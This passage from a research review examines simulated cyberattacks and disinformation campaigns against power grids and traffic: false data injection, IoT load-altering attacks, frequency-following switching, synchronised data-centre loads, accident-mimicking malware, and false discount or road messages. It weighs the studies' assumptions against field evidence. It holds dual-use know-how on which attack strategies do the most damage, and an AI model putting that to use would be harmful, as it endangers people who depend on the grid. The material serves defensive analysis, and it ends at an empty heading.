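Large grids usually follow the N-1 rule, which requires that if any one of the N components is lost, the others stay within their limits. The rule gives operators room for error that the smallest simulations lack.

Suppose two identical lines supply a town, and each can carry 100 megawatts. An operator who follows the N-1 rule sends no more than 100 megawatts in total, so that either line could carry everything if the other failed. If false data hide another 30 megawatts of demand on top of that, each line carries 65 megawatts instead of 50, and neither overloads. The false data lead to an overload only if one line fails, because the other then has to carry all 130 megawatts.

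Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks*, found that false data from a well-informed attacker could create a hidden risk that lines would overload if another component failed. They tested this on an artificial model of the Texas grid with 2,000 connection points.

A year later, the same team reached a more reassuring conclusion in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) concluded that such attacks can do only "extremely limited" physical harm to a grid that follows the N-1 rule, if its operator continually checks what each possible failure would do and dispatches generators accordingly. Attacks that earlier researchers had designed against a simpler model of dispatch failed to overload lines in the more realistic one, because the operator didn't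 respond as the attacker expected.

Chu and colleagues then searched for the worst attack against the realistic operator by an attacker who knew the whole system. To do physical harm, this attacker had to control a large portion of the measurements and also physically cause an outage. Liu and colleagues' example required control of far fewer measurements, only 10 meters, but that was enough to change one number in the control room, not necessarily to overload anything.

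The two teams tested for different failures. A line can be well within its limit while the generators lose synchronism, so a search for overloaded lines doesn't rule out the instability that Jafari and colleagues reported. Whether an informed attacker could cause it on a large grid that follows the N-1 criterion remains an open question.

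## Simulations of manipulated demand and spreading failures

A load-altering attack changes demand itself by switching many electrical devices together, whereas false data mislead an operator about demand. The forecasting software, meters and weather data all work as they should during the attack. Researchers have simulated such attacks on networks with thousands of connection points, and their results differ widely. A 1% rise in demand cuts off power to most of a country in one simulation but has no noticeable effect in another.

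### Why a million heaters are easier to predict than one

A water heater that draws 2 kilowatts and runs a tenth of the time uses 0.2 kilowatts on average, but nobody can predict whether it will be on at a given moment. The total demand of a million such heaters is easy to predict because it averages 200 megawatts and, if each heater switches independently of the others, typically deviates from that average by only 0.6 megawatts, or 0.3%. Engineers call this load diversity. The percentage is so small because average demand grows in proportion to the number of heaters, while the typical deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

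Real devices are not fully independent, since a cold evening turns many heaters on together. A forecasting model can learn this pattern from past records, but those records do not include attacks. If an attacker controls 5% of the heaters and switches them all on when nine in ten of them are off, demand jumps by 90 megawatts, 150 times the typical deviation. Demand also surges after a blackout because devices that usually run at different times come on together, though by accident.

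*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) explains that operators forecast demand by assuming customers as a group will behave as they did before under similar conditions. Coordinated switching of devices breaks that assumption. The attacker might switch the devices once, causing a single jump in demand, or keep switching them in response to the grid's frequency. The two attacks work differently, and most of the large simulations cover only single jumps.

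### How a cascade spreads, and why it stops

Suppose three identical lines supply a region. Each carries 40 units of power and has a capacity of 50. If one fails, the other two have to carry 60 each, so they also fail and the region loses power. If each line had a capacity of 65, the other two could carry the load and the failure would not spread.

Extra demand can start a cascade or remove the spare capacity that would have stopped one. If three lines each have a capacity of 65 units, a 10% rise in demand that increases the load on each from 40 to 44 units overloads none of them. But if one line then fails, the other two must carry 66 units each, which exceeds their capacity. A 1% rise can overload all three lines at once only if they are almost full beforehand, for example if each carries 49.6 units and has a capacity of 50.

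The N-1 rule forbids that starting point. Three lines with a capacity of 50 units each could carry no more than 100 units in total, or 33.3 each, and a 1% rise in demand would take each to 33.7.

### A 1% rise that cuts off most of a country

Soltan and colleagues simulated an attacker who controls many internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters, but does not know the layout of the grid. They used separate models for frequency and for line failures because they knew of no large, realistic frequency model open to academics.

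The frequency model had nine connection points and 315 megawatts of demand. A sudden rise in demand of about 30% pulled the frequency so low that protective relays disconnected the generators, and the grid shut down in less than ten seconds. A sudden fall of about 20% pushed the frequency too high, with the same result. Some smaller jumps in demand took the frequency past the safety limit only when the generators had less inertia, as happens when wind and solar power replace heavy spinning machines.

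A simulation of line failures used data on the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008. A 1% rise in demand at every load, about 210 megawatts in total or the power used by 210,000 air conditioners, overloaded some lines. Each failure shifted power to other lines, and after five rounds 263 of the 3,693 lines had failed and 86% of demand had lost supply.

The same 1% rise on the 2004 version of the grid brought down one line and cut off nobody. A 10% rise brought down 11 lines and cut off 46% of demand. Soltan and colleagues suggest that the 2008 grid may have been more vulnerable because more of its lines were loaded close to their limits.

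The attacker could also leave total demand almost unchanged, so that the frequency would give little warning. On the 2008 grid, raising demand at random in some places and lowering it in others, by about 80 megawatts in all, caused 77 lines to fail and cut off 85% of demand. On the 2004 grid, changes ten times as large at each point caused three lines to fail but cut off no supply.

A slower attack could raise costs without causing any failure. When demand rose by 5% at the peak, the simulated operator had to call on reserve generators, and the cost of running the grid rose by about 5% to 20%, depending on the number of reserve generators and the price of their power.

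Soltan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully model protections such as preventive load shedding, so their cascades may show only the worst case. They also point out that air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which makes a sharp jump in demand harder to produce. They add that all the devices have to be on the same grid.

### The same attacks with protections added

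Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, added the missing protections. Their most direct evidence is a test on the same nine-point network with a 15% rise in demand, run twice with only the automatic load shedding changed. Relays disconnected every generator in the run without load shedding. In the other run, the relays cut off 15% of demand in two steps, the frequency recovered, and every line and generator stayed in service.

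The researchers then modelled a real regional grid in North America with more than 5,000 connection points and about 82,000 megawatts of demand. They agreed with its operator not to name it.

| Sudden change in demand | Soltan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues, large grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | Polish grid, 2008: 86% of demand lost; 2004: none lost | No protection acts |
| 10% rise | Polish grid, 2004: 46% of demand lost | Relays shed 5% of demand |
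| 30% rise | Nine-point grid: complete shutdown | Relays shed 25% of demand; parts of the grid run at different frequencies |
| 20% fall | Nine-point grid: complete shutdown | Not tested |
| 30% fall | Not tested | Relays disconnect 25% of generation; frequency recovers |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a complete blackout would be very hard to cause. Avoiding one means the operator does not have to restart the whole grid from nothing, which can take days. But many customers can still lose supply without a blackout in their sense. A quarter of demand on this grid is about 20,000 megawatts, more than twice the highest normal demand in the Swiss data that Chen and Tan used.

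The attacks also had to be very large. Raising demand on this grid by 10% would take more than eight million air conditioners, and raising it by 30% would take about 24 million.

### What divides the two results

Much of the disagreement is about how close the grid is to its limits when the attack begins. Huang and colleagues note that the Texas grid's reserve for meeting the N-1 rule is nearly four times the size of a 1% rise at peak demand. They conclude that the grid in the Polish data did not meet the rule. If so, the 86% figure is a poor guide to grids that meet the rule.

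Soltan and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that extra demand changes the flow of power on different lines from those affected by the loss of a generator, so a grid prepared for one may not be prepared for the other. Huang and colleagues accept that the flows differ, but think that a 1% rise in demand across the whole grid is unlikely to increase the flow on most lines by much more than 1%. That seems right for small, evenly spread increases. However, some lines in Huang and colleagues' grid were overloaded before the attack, and they assumed that the relays would not disconnect those lines.

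The models also treat overloaded lines differently. Soltan and colleagues' 2018 model removes a line as soon as it exceeds its rated capacity. In Huang and colleagues' 2019 model, a relay disconnects the line after a delay, which is shorter for larger overloads. With the settings in their paper, the delay starts only when the current is more than twice the line's limit, so the toy lines carrying 60 units against a capacity of 50 would stay in service indefinitely. Real lines can tolerate some overload, but they heat up and sag, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a sagging line may touch vegetation and fail. The 2018 model therefore probably removes overloaded lines too soon, and the 2019 model may keep them in service too long. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks*, a follow-up by the 2018 team, also considers lines that tolerate an overload for a time, and examines whether an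 operator could clear the overload quickly by adjusting the generators.

The 2019 study covers only attacks spread evenly over the grid, so it does not address the 2018 result in which demand rose in some places and fell in others. Huang and colleagues also assume that protective equipment works as intended, though they note that some past blackouts began when a misconfigured device failed to act.

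One of Huang and colleagues' reassuring results depends on how long the simulation runs. They raised demand, waited for the relays to shed load, and then lowered demand sharply. The frequency overshot and settled just below the level at which generators disconnect immediately, but above a lower level at which, under the paper's settings, they disconnect after 30 seconds. The test therefore shows that this attack caused no immediate loss of generators, which is all that Huang and colleagues claim. Some generators would have disconnected if the frequency had stayed there for 30 seconds.

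### Switching that follows the frequency

A single jump in demand cannot make a stable linear model of the grid unstable, because it is a bounded external input. An attacker who switches demand in response to the grid's frequency can make the model unstable, because the switching adds a feedback loop of the kind covered by the small gain theorem. Lowering demand when the frequency is high and raising it when the frequency is low reinforces each swing, and the swings grow once this effect exceeds the grid's damping.

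This timing helps even an attacker with too few devices to keep the swings growing. Suppose the speed of the damped oscillator from the control-theory section represents the frequency's deviation from normal. With a damping ratio of 0.05, switching on a load of size L once moves the frequency by at most 0.93L. Switching the same load on and off in time with the swings increases the deviation to about 6.4L, nearly seven times as much, and the deviation comes within 5% of that level after ten swings.

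*Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Adhikari and Maple, 2020) applied the eigenvalue test to this distinction on standard test networks. In a network with 39 connection points, 200 megawatts of load that followed the frequency destabilised the grid. Switching the same 200 megawatts once at the same point caused a minor disturbance, and the frequency quickly recovered.

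The researchers tried the frequency-following attack at 29 points, and it destabilised the grid at only one. The minimum gain also varied more than tenfold depending on which generator's frequency the attacker followed. An attacker who did not know the network would probably have chosen a point where the attack failed. Similarly, random changes almost always failed in Jafari and colleagues' study of false readings.

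Most of the analysis uses linear equations, but in a simplified nonlinear model, the grid became unstable at gains within about 3% of the predicted values. Leaving out grid protections seems a greater weakness. Lakshminarayana and colleagues assume the attacker has enough load to keep responding until the frequency is 2 hertz from normal. In Huang and colleagues' model, automatic load shedding starts at about a third of that deviation. Shedding would raise the frequency and might disconnect some of the attacker's devices, but the attacker's loop would continue through any that remained.

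Huang and colleagues model protections but not continuous switching that follows the frequency, while Lakshminarayana and colleagues model this switching but leave load shedding to future work.

### Data centres that swing in step

Load diversity can also fail inside a single building. A data centre that rents computers to many customers runs hundreds of jobs at once. Training a large language model often alternates between intense calculation, which draws a lot of power, and short waits for data, which draw much less. These swings in power use largely cancel as long as the jobs peak at different times.

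Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rented Oscillations*, measured this pattern on a graphics processor and used it to model a whole facility. They compared three mixtures of jobs with the same average demand:

| Training jobs in the facility | Swing in total demand, as a share of the average |
|---|---|
| Many jobs with widely spread rhythms | 12% |
| Three large jobs with 40% of the demand, the rest spread out | 29% |
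| One job, or many jobs in perfect step | 58% |

Nobody coordinated the jobs in the second row. Jobs with slightly different rhythms drift in and out of step, so two that repeat 10 and 11 times every 10 seconds reinforce each other once in that period. These coincidences average out across many jobs but not across three large ones. An hourly forecast could be correct in all three cases, because the swings happen within seconds and leave the hourly average unchanged.

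The researchers also ran a small physical test, with permission, on one of the world's 20 most powerful supercomputers. They made several of its processors work and pause together once a second. In a laboratory about a kilometre away, connected to the same substation, the voltage rose and fell by 0.2 volts in the same rhythm. This shows that coordinated computing can be detected outside the building, but a change that small would do no harm.

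To study larger swings, the researchers simulated a data centre with an average demand of 420 megawatts on a network with 68 connection points. The grid remained formally stable throughout, so in this report's terms the attack forced an oscillation without causing instability. The oscillation could still become large, because the generator controllers that normally damp such swings have limited output. When the controllers reached their limits, the worst-affected generator's response was about nine times as large as the linear model predicted. The simulated grid also acquired a new pattern of oscillation with a damping ratio of only about 0.5%, so without further forcing each swing would be 97% as large as the last. The researchers had reduced the worst-affected generator's inertia to 70% of its original value to make the effect easier to see, so the figure of nine doesn't describe a typical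 grid.

An attacker who rents many computers can cause the same swing in demand as ordinary customers whose jobs happen to synchronise. Alexakis and colleagues say that the two cases are hard to distinguish by computing activity alone. Their detection method identifies the jobs responsible for a swing and leaves the data centre's operator to judge intent.

Their remedy doesn't depend on intent either. It slows some jobs slightly and shifts their timing so that the peaks of some coincide with the troughs of others. In a test, 20 real computers drew about 9 kilowatts, which the researchers scaled up to represent a 1,000-megawatt facility on a simulated national grid. When the attacker controlled every job, retiming cut the swing in demand by 84% and the swing in a nearby generator's frequency by 70%. Before retiming, that frequency swing was typically about 0.07 hertz, smaller than the 0.125-hertz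 drop that a 1% jump in demand caused on Huang and colleagues' grid without setting off any protection. A repeated swing can strain equipment in ways that a single drop does not, but the study reports no disconnected generators or customers.

### A headline probability about batteries

Large batteries connected to the grid earn money by supplying power when the frequency falls and absorbing it when the frequency rises. One company's software often controls many of them, so they already charge and discharge together by design. The September 2026 Help Net Security article *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* describes a model by the London firm Centrii. The model estimates a 92.1% probability of at least one major attack affecting a million people or more by 2031. With mandatory security certification and quarterly drills, the estimate falls to 61.4%.

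These figures come from 10,000 simulated futures. The modellers chose how often attackers break in, and assumed that attackers' abilities grow by 15% a year and installed storage by 25 to 35% a year. No such attack has happened, so there is no record to check the break-in rates against. Help Net Security warns that the results reflect the modellers' assumptions at least as much as they reflect the grid.

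In a simpler calculation, if the chance of a major attack is p every year, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, so the answer follows directly from the value assumed for p.

| Assumed chance per year | Chance of at least one attack in five years |
|---|---|
| 40% | 92% |
| 17% | 61% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 1% |

Assuming 40% a year gives a headline figure close to Centrii's, while assuming 0.2% gives 1%. Running the model 10,000 times doesn't show which assumption is better. It reduces the random error to about a quarter of a percentage point, which makes the decimal place in 92.1% look meaningful, but that error measures only the randomness of the simulation.

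The Centrii document behind the article also gives two estimates of how many batteries an attacker would need. They differ by a factor of about a hundred, and the document does not reconcile them. One is for a whole interconnected grid. The other extrapolates from a study by Afzal and colleagues, in which 15% of a battery fleet's power could push the frequency outside its normal operating range. Pushing the frequency out of that range is also much less severe than destabilising a grid, as the simulations with load shedding show.

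### Attacks that look like accidents

Rafael Narezzi, Centrii's chief executive, told Help Net Security that a hostile swing and a profitable one look identical in the frequency record, because grid operators pay batteries to change their output quickly. He suggests looking at timing instead. A healthy battery damps each change in frequency by opposing it, while an attacker's battery would reinforce the change. But a badly tuned controller can also reinforce a swing, so timing can be used to identify a harmful response but not to determine whether it was intended.

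An attacker could make the problem harder by copying a real accident. *Availability Attacks on Computing Systems through Alteration of Environmental Control* (Chung, Kalbarczyk and Iyer, 2019) presents malware that learns to do this. The researchers tested it in a simulation of the cooling system for Blue Waters, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. They assumed the attacker already had access to the building's control network and could read its cooling records, but could not see the supercomputer's failure reports.

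The malware had to use the cooling records to identify when the computer had failed. A computer that is off produces no heat, so the water leaving the room is cooler than usual. Using this sign, the malware found 23 events in nine months of records, including three of the five system-wide outages. The other two outages were too short to affect the water temperature noticeably. The malware then kept the seven events with clearly abnormal cooling readings as patterns to imitate.

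One real accident followed such a pattern. During maintenance on the campus water supply, the flow to the computer increased and the control system partly closed its valves. The valves were still partly closed when the maintenance ended, so the flow dropped sharply, and some of the computer's cabinets overheated and shut down. An attacker who reproduced this event would produce readings that an engineer had already seen and explained. Chung and colleagues point out that the operator can run the same search first and correct the control rules that allowed the accident.

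If an attack and an accident produce identical readings, an investigator cannot use those readings to tell them apart. If accidents of a certain kind are 99 times as common as attacks, for example, the investigator should put the chance of an attack at 1% both before and after seeing the readings. To learn more, the investigator needs other evidence, such as a record of which commands reached the equipment and who sent them.

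Grid operators may not hold that evidence. Narezzi says that for batteries, manufacturers and the firms that trade the batteries' output hold it, perhaps a dozen companies in all. He cites the Spanish blackout of April 2025. A panel of 49 experts took eleven months to reach its conclusions and did not attribute the blackout to a cyberattack. Some of the power plants that disconnected first had kept no recordings, and the investigators had to estimate what set off the collapse.

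## Surveys and simulations of a misled public

An attacker who controls no devices can still try to change demand by persuading people to switch theirs on. A false message about cheap electricity or a closed road could make thousands of people do the same thing at once, and a forecast based on their past behaviour would not predict it. Researchers have studied this threat mainly by asking people what they would do and then simulating the result. Field trials of genuine messages help show how far to trust the answers.

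### False discounts in London

*How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 5,124 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw a text message offering 50% off electricity between 8 and 10 p.m. They rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their electricity use and to forward the message to friends. The sender was either a stranger or a friend, and in some versions the recipient had to click a link to get the discount.

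The researchers converted each rating x into a probability in three ways: x/10, (x/10)² and (x/10)³. A rating of 5 becomes 50%, 25% or 12.5%. The lower values allow for people who overstate their willingness to act. But a rating of 10 becomes 100% in every version, so the researchers always assumed that everyone who claimed to be certain would act.

The simulations used social networks of a million people, each assigned the answers of a randomly chosen participant. The attacker's message went to 10%, 20% or 30% of them, and recipients considered forwarding it to one, two or three friends. In one version of the model, every copy a person received was a new chance to persuade them. In another, a person acted after hearing from a certain number of friends. The simulation stopped after one round of forwarding because an earlier study of a billion online messages had found that most travel no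 further.

Between 3.2% and 26.8% of the population complied. At the lowest estimates, about one person complied for every three the attacker contacted, and at the highest, nearly nine for every ten. Messages without a link always led to more compliance than messages with one.

#### From compliance to a blackout

The layout of London's distribution network is not public, so Raman and colleagues built a substitute from road maps, assuming that power lines follow roads. In their model, lines branch out from nine substations like trees. A line fails if its peak flow rises more than 10% above normal, and everything beyond it loses power.

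| Homes with an electric car | Spare capacity on each line | Share of residents complying | Share losing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 9.4% | 5.6% |
| 15% | 10% | 26.8% | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 17% | 35.4% |
| 20% | 15% | 17% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 17% | 1.4% |

The simulated grid therefore has no single breaking point. A line that serves many homes overloads when

share complying × average rise in their use > spare capacity

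If 17% of homes comply and each uses 60% more power, demand on the line rises by 10.2%. That overloads a line with 10% to spare but not one with 15%.

Assumptions about investment matter even more. If London in 2025 had the electric cars projected for that year but only the power lines of 2020, 5% compliance would black out the whole city, because the new cars would have used up much of the spare capacity. If engineers had already built the lines needed for 2030, fewer than 20% of residents would lose power even if everyone complied.

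The failure rule also seems too strict. As the article states it, the rule covers every line, including one that serves a single house. That house would lose power if it used 11% more than its usual peak, whereas real homes can run an oven and a kettle together. The strict rule may explain why the simulated outages were scattered across the city. The model also does not produce a cascade in this report's sense, because when a branch of a tree-shaped network fails, the lines between it and the substation carry less power and are not overloaded by the failure.

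Raman and colleagues left out load shedding, arguing that it might not protect homes because utilities prioritise businesses and critical services. But cutting off some streets could keep the main lines working and make the outage much smaller than a full blackout.

The published conclusion is more cautious than the one in the preprint. Raman, AlShebli and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2019 preprint that false discounts could cause blackouts across the city. The published abstract adds the condition "if the grid is heavily loaded". The preprint also let people forward the message repeatedly and used only the simplest conversion from ratings to probabilities.

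### False road information in Chicago

Several of the same researchers then studied traffic. In *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021) ran three surveys using the same 0 to 10 scale.

| Message | People surveyed | Rated their likelihood of acting at 6 or more | Rated their likelihood of forwarding at 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reporting an accident and asking drivers to avoid a road | 3,301 | 89% | 55% |
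| Road sign announcing a closure ahead | 1,000 | 97% | not asked |
| Text advertising a one-day sale at a shop | 1,000 | 50% | 47% |

The researchers did not treat these figures as compliance rates, because people may overstate their willingness. They simulated a day of traffic in Chicago, with more than five million trips, at several levels of compliance. In the main scenario, false reports persuaded drivers to avoid ten streets for 24 hours.

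#### What the intractability proof protects against

Waniek and colleagues proved that choosing the streets that would disrupt traffic most is an NP-complete problem. No known method solves every large case of such a problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The result holds even in a simplified model where drivers never slow one another down. Chicago's road map has about 235,000 one-way sections, which gives roughly 10⁴⁷ ways to choose ten of them, far too many to try one by one.

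The proof means that an attacker can't count on finding the worst possible set of streets, but it gives little protection against one who will settle for a bad set. It also concerns the hardest cases among all possible road networks, so the problem could be easier for a particular city. The difficulty comes from the number of combinations, and an attacker choosing a single street has only 235,000 options to compare.

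The paper also proves that a different task, finding the fewest streets that cause a given amount of disruption, is hard even to approximate. This theorem rules out methods that can get arbitrarily close to the minimum, but not a method that never needs more than, say, twice the minimum. Neither theorem covers false advertisements that draw drivers towards one place.

Intractability also limits the defender, because a city that cannot calculate the worst attack cannot prove that its roads would withstand it. The city has to test them against plausible attacks instead.

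#### What the simulated attacks achieved

The researchers tested a simple heuristic that uses only the road map and picks, one at a time, streets that lie on many shortest routes. With half of all drivers complying, 9.28% had longer journeys and 7.33% had shorter ones. When the simulated attacker chose streets at random, the figures were 5.49% and 5.57%. The heuristic delayed about 70% more drivers than random selection did, without solving the intractable problem. Some journeys became faster because other drivers had left those routes.

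Severe delays depended strongly on compliance. At 75% compliance, about 29,300 trips took at least an hour longer, which is less than 0.6% of the day's trips. At 25% compliance, the number fell by about 96%, to about 1,100.

The disruption spread furthest when all ten targeted streets were in the business district. At 75% compliance, its effects were considerable as far as 2 kilometres from the nearest target. But about 100 metres from a target, affected streets gained some 2,300 vehicles over the day, compared with 5,300 when the targets were spread across the city.

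These percentages are shares of all drivers, not just those who receive the message. At 75%, an attacker would have to reach and convince three-quarters of the city's drivers and keep them convinced all day. The false sale needed fewer people. When a tenth of the vehicles passing within a kilometre of the shop diverted to it, about 20,000, traffic built up nearby, but most trips that stayed more than a kilometre away had almost no delay.

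The model does not include a traffic forecast. Drivers take the shortest route by distance and stay on it however congested it becomes. With live navigation, they might avoid the congestion or all move to the same side street. The study shows that false information can cause congestion, but it leaves out the feedback loop that could make traffic unstable.

### A grid joined to a social network

*Threat from being Social* (Pan, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) modelled a rumour of low electricity prices spreading through a social network for a utility's customers. The model linked each point of demand on standard test grids to one account in a sample of real Facebook connections. An account holder who believed the rumour raised demand at that point by up to 25%. When a line in the model fails, its power moves to other lines, so failures can cascade.

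In one run on a grid with 300 connection points, ten users who raised their demand set off a cascade of five rounds. However, a demand point on such a grid normally represents a town or a district. In the model, each point has a single account, so one person's belief can change the electricity use of thousands of people.

The researchers also assumed how persuasive users were instead of measuring it. They set the chance that one user would convince another to a random value, with an average of a half. At that rate, a rumour started by a few people can reach most of a well-connected group, whereas the London study cited evidence that most online messages hardly spread.

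Misleading more people at the start did not always cause more failures. Pan and colleagues suggest that a rise in demand at a few points can overload lines that could handle an evenly spread rise. Soltan and colleagues' simulation on the Polish grid supports this, since moving demand between places caused failures with little change in the total. Spreading the rumour as widely as possible, without regard to the grid, did not reliably cause more damage than choosing targets at random. In the most damaging method, the attacker reassessed the grid after each failure, which requires much more knowledge than writing a convincing message.

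### What people do when the message is real

What drivers say in a survey can differ greatly from what they do on the road. In *Driver response to variable message sign information in London* (2002), Bonsall, Hounsell and colleagues compared drivers' answers to a questionnaire with their response to a real message on electronic road signs. Only a third of drivers saw the information, and the number who diverted was a fifth of what the questionnaire had predicted. In Chicago, 89% said they would probably avoid an accident. If the same ratio held there, only about 18% would do so, and severe delays were already rare at 25%.

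The ratio did not hold in another British city, where the signs were new and about as many drivers diverted as the questionnaire had predicted. Bonsall and colleagues suspected that London's questionnaire had attracted unusually responsive drivers, and that routine notices about future events had made London's signs less effective for urgent warnings. A study of Southampton, *Evaluating the effects of variable message signs in an urban network*, found that people understood the signs well, but few of those who kept travel diaries changed their route because of them.

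#### Genuine electricity offers

The London message has a close match in electricity. *A Demand-Side Alternative to Renewable Curtailment* (Lopez Garcia, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2026) tested real offers on 120,000 households in Great Britain and Spain in the summer of 2025. Most of the researchers worked for the group that owns Octopus Energy, the electricity supplier. Customers learned of each offer by email a day ahead, and the researchers compared their electricity use with that of a control group.

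| Offer | Rise in hourly use, Great Britain | Rise in hourly use, Spain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% discount | 14% | 7% |
| Free electricity | 31% | 13% |
| Free electricity plus a payment for using it | 34% | 13% |

These are averages over everyone who received the offer, including people who ignored it, so they combine two factors in the overload formula, the share who comply and how much more they use. If 30% of customers received a false 50% discount and responded as the British households did, total household demand would rise by 0.3 × 14%, or 4.2%. That is less than half the spare capacity in Raman and colleagues' main scenario. A false offer of free electricity would raise demand by 9.3%, close to that capacity.

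This estimate could be too high or too low. The trial took place when electricity was plentiful, so the same extra use would be a smaller percentage of demand on a winter evening. But British homes with electric cars responded much more strongly, and their number is growing. Small groups of homes will also vary around the average, so a local line could overload even if the main lines did not.

A separate trial in northern England shows the two factors more clearly. About 20% of invited customers signed up for periods of free electricity. Those the supplier then notified used 0.417 kilowatt-hours more during an event, equivalent to about 0.08 per invited customer.

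Participation can be higher when a supplier promotes a scheme all winter. According to the British Institute of Energy Economics (BIEE, 2023), Octopus invited 1.4 million customers to 13 sessions in which it paid them to use less electricity, and half signed up. Of those who signed up, 91% opted in at least once, 55% at least six times and 7% every time. These figures imply that about 16% to 33% of invited customers opted in to an average session. The lowest London estimate, about one complying person for every three contacted, is near the top of that range, so it is high but not absurd. However, opting in does not show how much a household changed its use.

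#### False offers and better wording

All of these trials used genuine messages from a known company or authority. Customers might trust an unknown sender less, but Raman and colleagues argue that people who regularly respond to their utility's requests would probably believe a well-made imitation. They ran no field experiment because a message without a link would leave no record of who had acted on it. Smart meters can now show changes in electricity use, as they did in Lopez Garcia and colleagues' trial, but they can't show whether someone forwarded the message, and an experiment would still have to deceive real customers.

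AI may make false messages more convincing or better tailored to each recipient, but neither the London nor the Chicago survey tested AI-written text. Better wording would not affect the two-thirds of London drivers who never saw the sign.

### Correcting a false message

Authorities who discover a false message can tell the public to ignore it. Raman and colleagues suggest notices on local television, but warn that demand may peak only minutes after the message. They didn't simulate such a correction. Their model also leaves out people warning their friends, because they assumed that customers would discover the deception only when the discount didn't appear on their bill. In practice, some would probably check with the supplier sooner.

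An official message can reduce electricity demand within minutes. On 6 September 2022, during a heatwave, California sent an alert to mobile phones asking people to cut their electricity use until 9 p.m. Within five minutes, demand was more than 2,100 megawatts below the hour-ahead forecast, according to EIA's *California consumers respond to appeals for electricity conservation during heat wave* (2022). That is about 4% of the day's peak.

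The alert was genuine, but it is the clearest field evidence that a message can shift a whole region's demand away from its forecast. An attacker would need similar reach and authority to do the same. Part of the gap between forecast and actual demand may have been ordinary forecast error. Anderson, Brewer and Ramadhani (2025), in *Digital Dispatch and Demand Response during Grid Emergencies*, used home thermostat data to estimate that the appeals during the heatwave cut peak demand by 800 to 1,300 megawatts.

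An operator could counter a false discount with the same kind of alert, without knowing who sent the discount or how many people believed it, because a request to use less power acts directly on the extra demand. Three findings suggest that the alert might not fully cancel the attack.

- **People may respond more readily to requests to use more.** In a British trial with 55,000 customers, Centre for Net Zero's *CrowdFlex report* (2025) found that paid requests raised use by 11.1% or cut it by 4.1%, although the payments for using more were smaller. The first figure is uncertain. The report calls all the effects statistically significant, but for four of the five groups asked to use more, the ranges in its summary include zero. NESO also found that some customers did not understand why they should use more, or were reluctant to do so.
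- **Repetition weakens ordinary appeals.** Anderson and colleagues found that California's routine appeals, which went out through social media and to subscribers, had a small effect that was already fading by the third day. The phone alert reversed the decline. It also made people in automatic energy-saving programmes less likely to override their thermostats, which more than tripled the effect of those programmes.
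- **Some demand comes back later.** When California's request ended at 9 p.m., demand rose above the forecast. An operator who corrects a false message would have to plan for that rise too.

To counter false traffic reports, Waniek and colleagues propose asking drivers near the supposed accident to confirm it. They wrote in 2021 that Waze, which served about 11% of navigation-app users in the United States, was the only common app with this function. Such a check could remove a false report from the app's map, but it would not reach drivers who had received the report by text message or seen a false sign.

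## Real incidents and public demonstrations

No publicly confirmed incident has yet combined an attacker, a predictive system, feedback that enlarged the disturbance, and a failure that spread from one part to the next. Several events have combined two or three of these.

| Case | Was there an adversary? | Was a predictive system involved? | Did feedback amplify the disturbance? | Did failure spread? |
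|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Yes, but his share in the crash is in dispute | Yes, in part | Yes | Yes |
| False Associated Press tweet, April 2013 | Yes | Possibly | Not shown | No |
| Waze demonstration, 2014 | Students, as a test | Yes | Not shown | No |
| Weckert's cart of phones, 2020 | An artist, as a performance | Yes | Not shown | No |
| Polish energy plants, December 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
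| US water utilities, July 2026 | Yes, not officially identified | No | No | No |
| French shop refrigeration, October 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | None found | Only in the planning | Yes | Yes |

"No" means no public account reports it. The last column counts only failures that caused further failures, so an attack that breaks 700 machines one by one counts as a "no".

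### The flash crash of 2010

Much of the trading in a modern market comes from programs that forecast prices a few seconds ahead and act on the forecast immediately. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% for the day when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official account by the staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, traced the fall to an investment company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The company's selling program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

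High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and then began trading them with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster.

Suppose each contract that the program sells changes hands m times before it reaches somebody who keeps it. The sale adds m contracts to the volume, so the program sells another 0.09m contracts in response. This loop feeds itself if m is above 1/0.09, or about 11. For example, each sale leads to 1.35 more if m is 15, but only 0.45 more if m is 5, in which case the effect dies out. The regulators did not calculate m, and prices don't follow volume exactly, but their account describes this kind of loop.

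The futures stopped falling after an automatic five-second pause, but the failure then spread to individual shares. Many automated traders stopped trading or withdrew their offers, and more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier.

The regulators' emphasis on one seller drew objections. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, said that the company's orders were legitimate and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume in those contracts. The regulators' own figures show that the program sold about 35,000 contracts while prices fell and the rest as they recovered. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that the high-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell. This suggests that programs can together produce an abnormal result even when each is behaving as it usually does.

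#### The spoofing conviction

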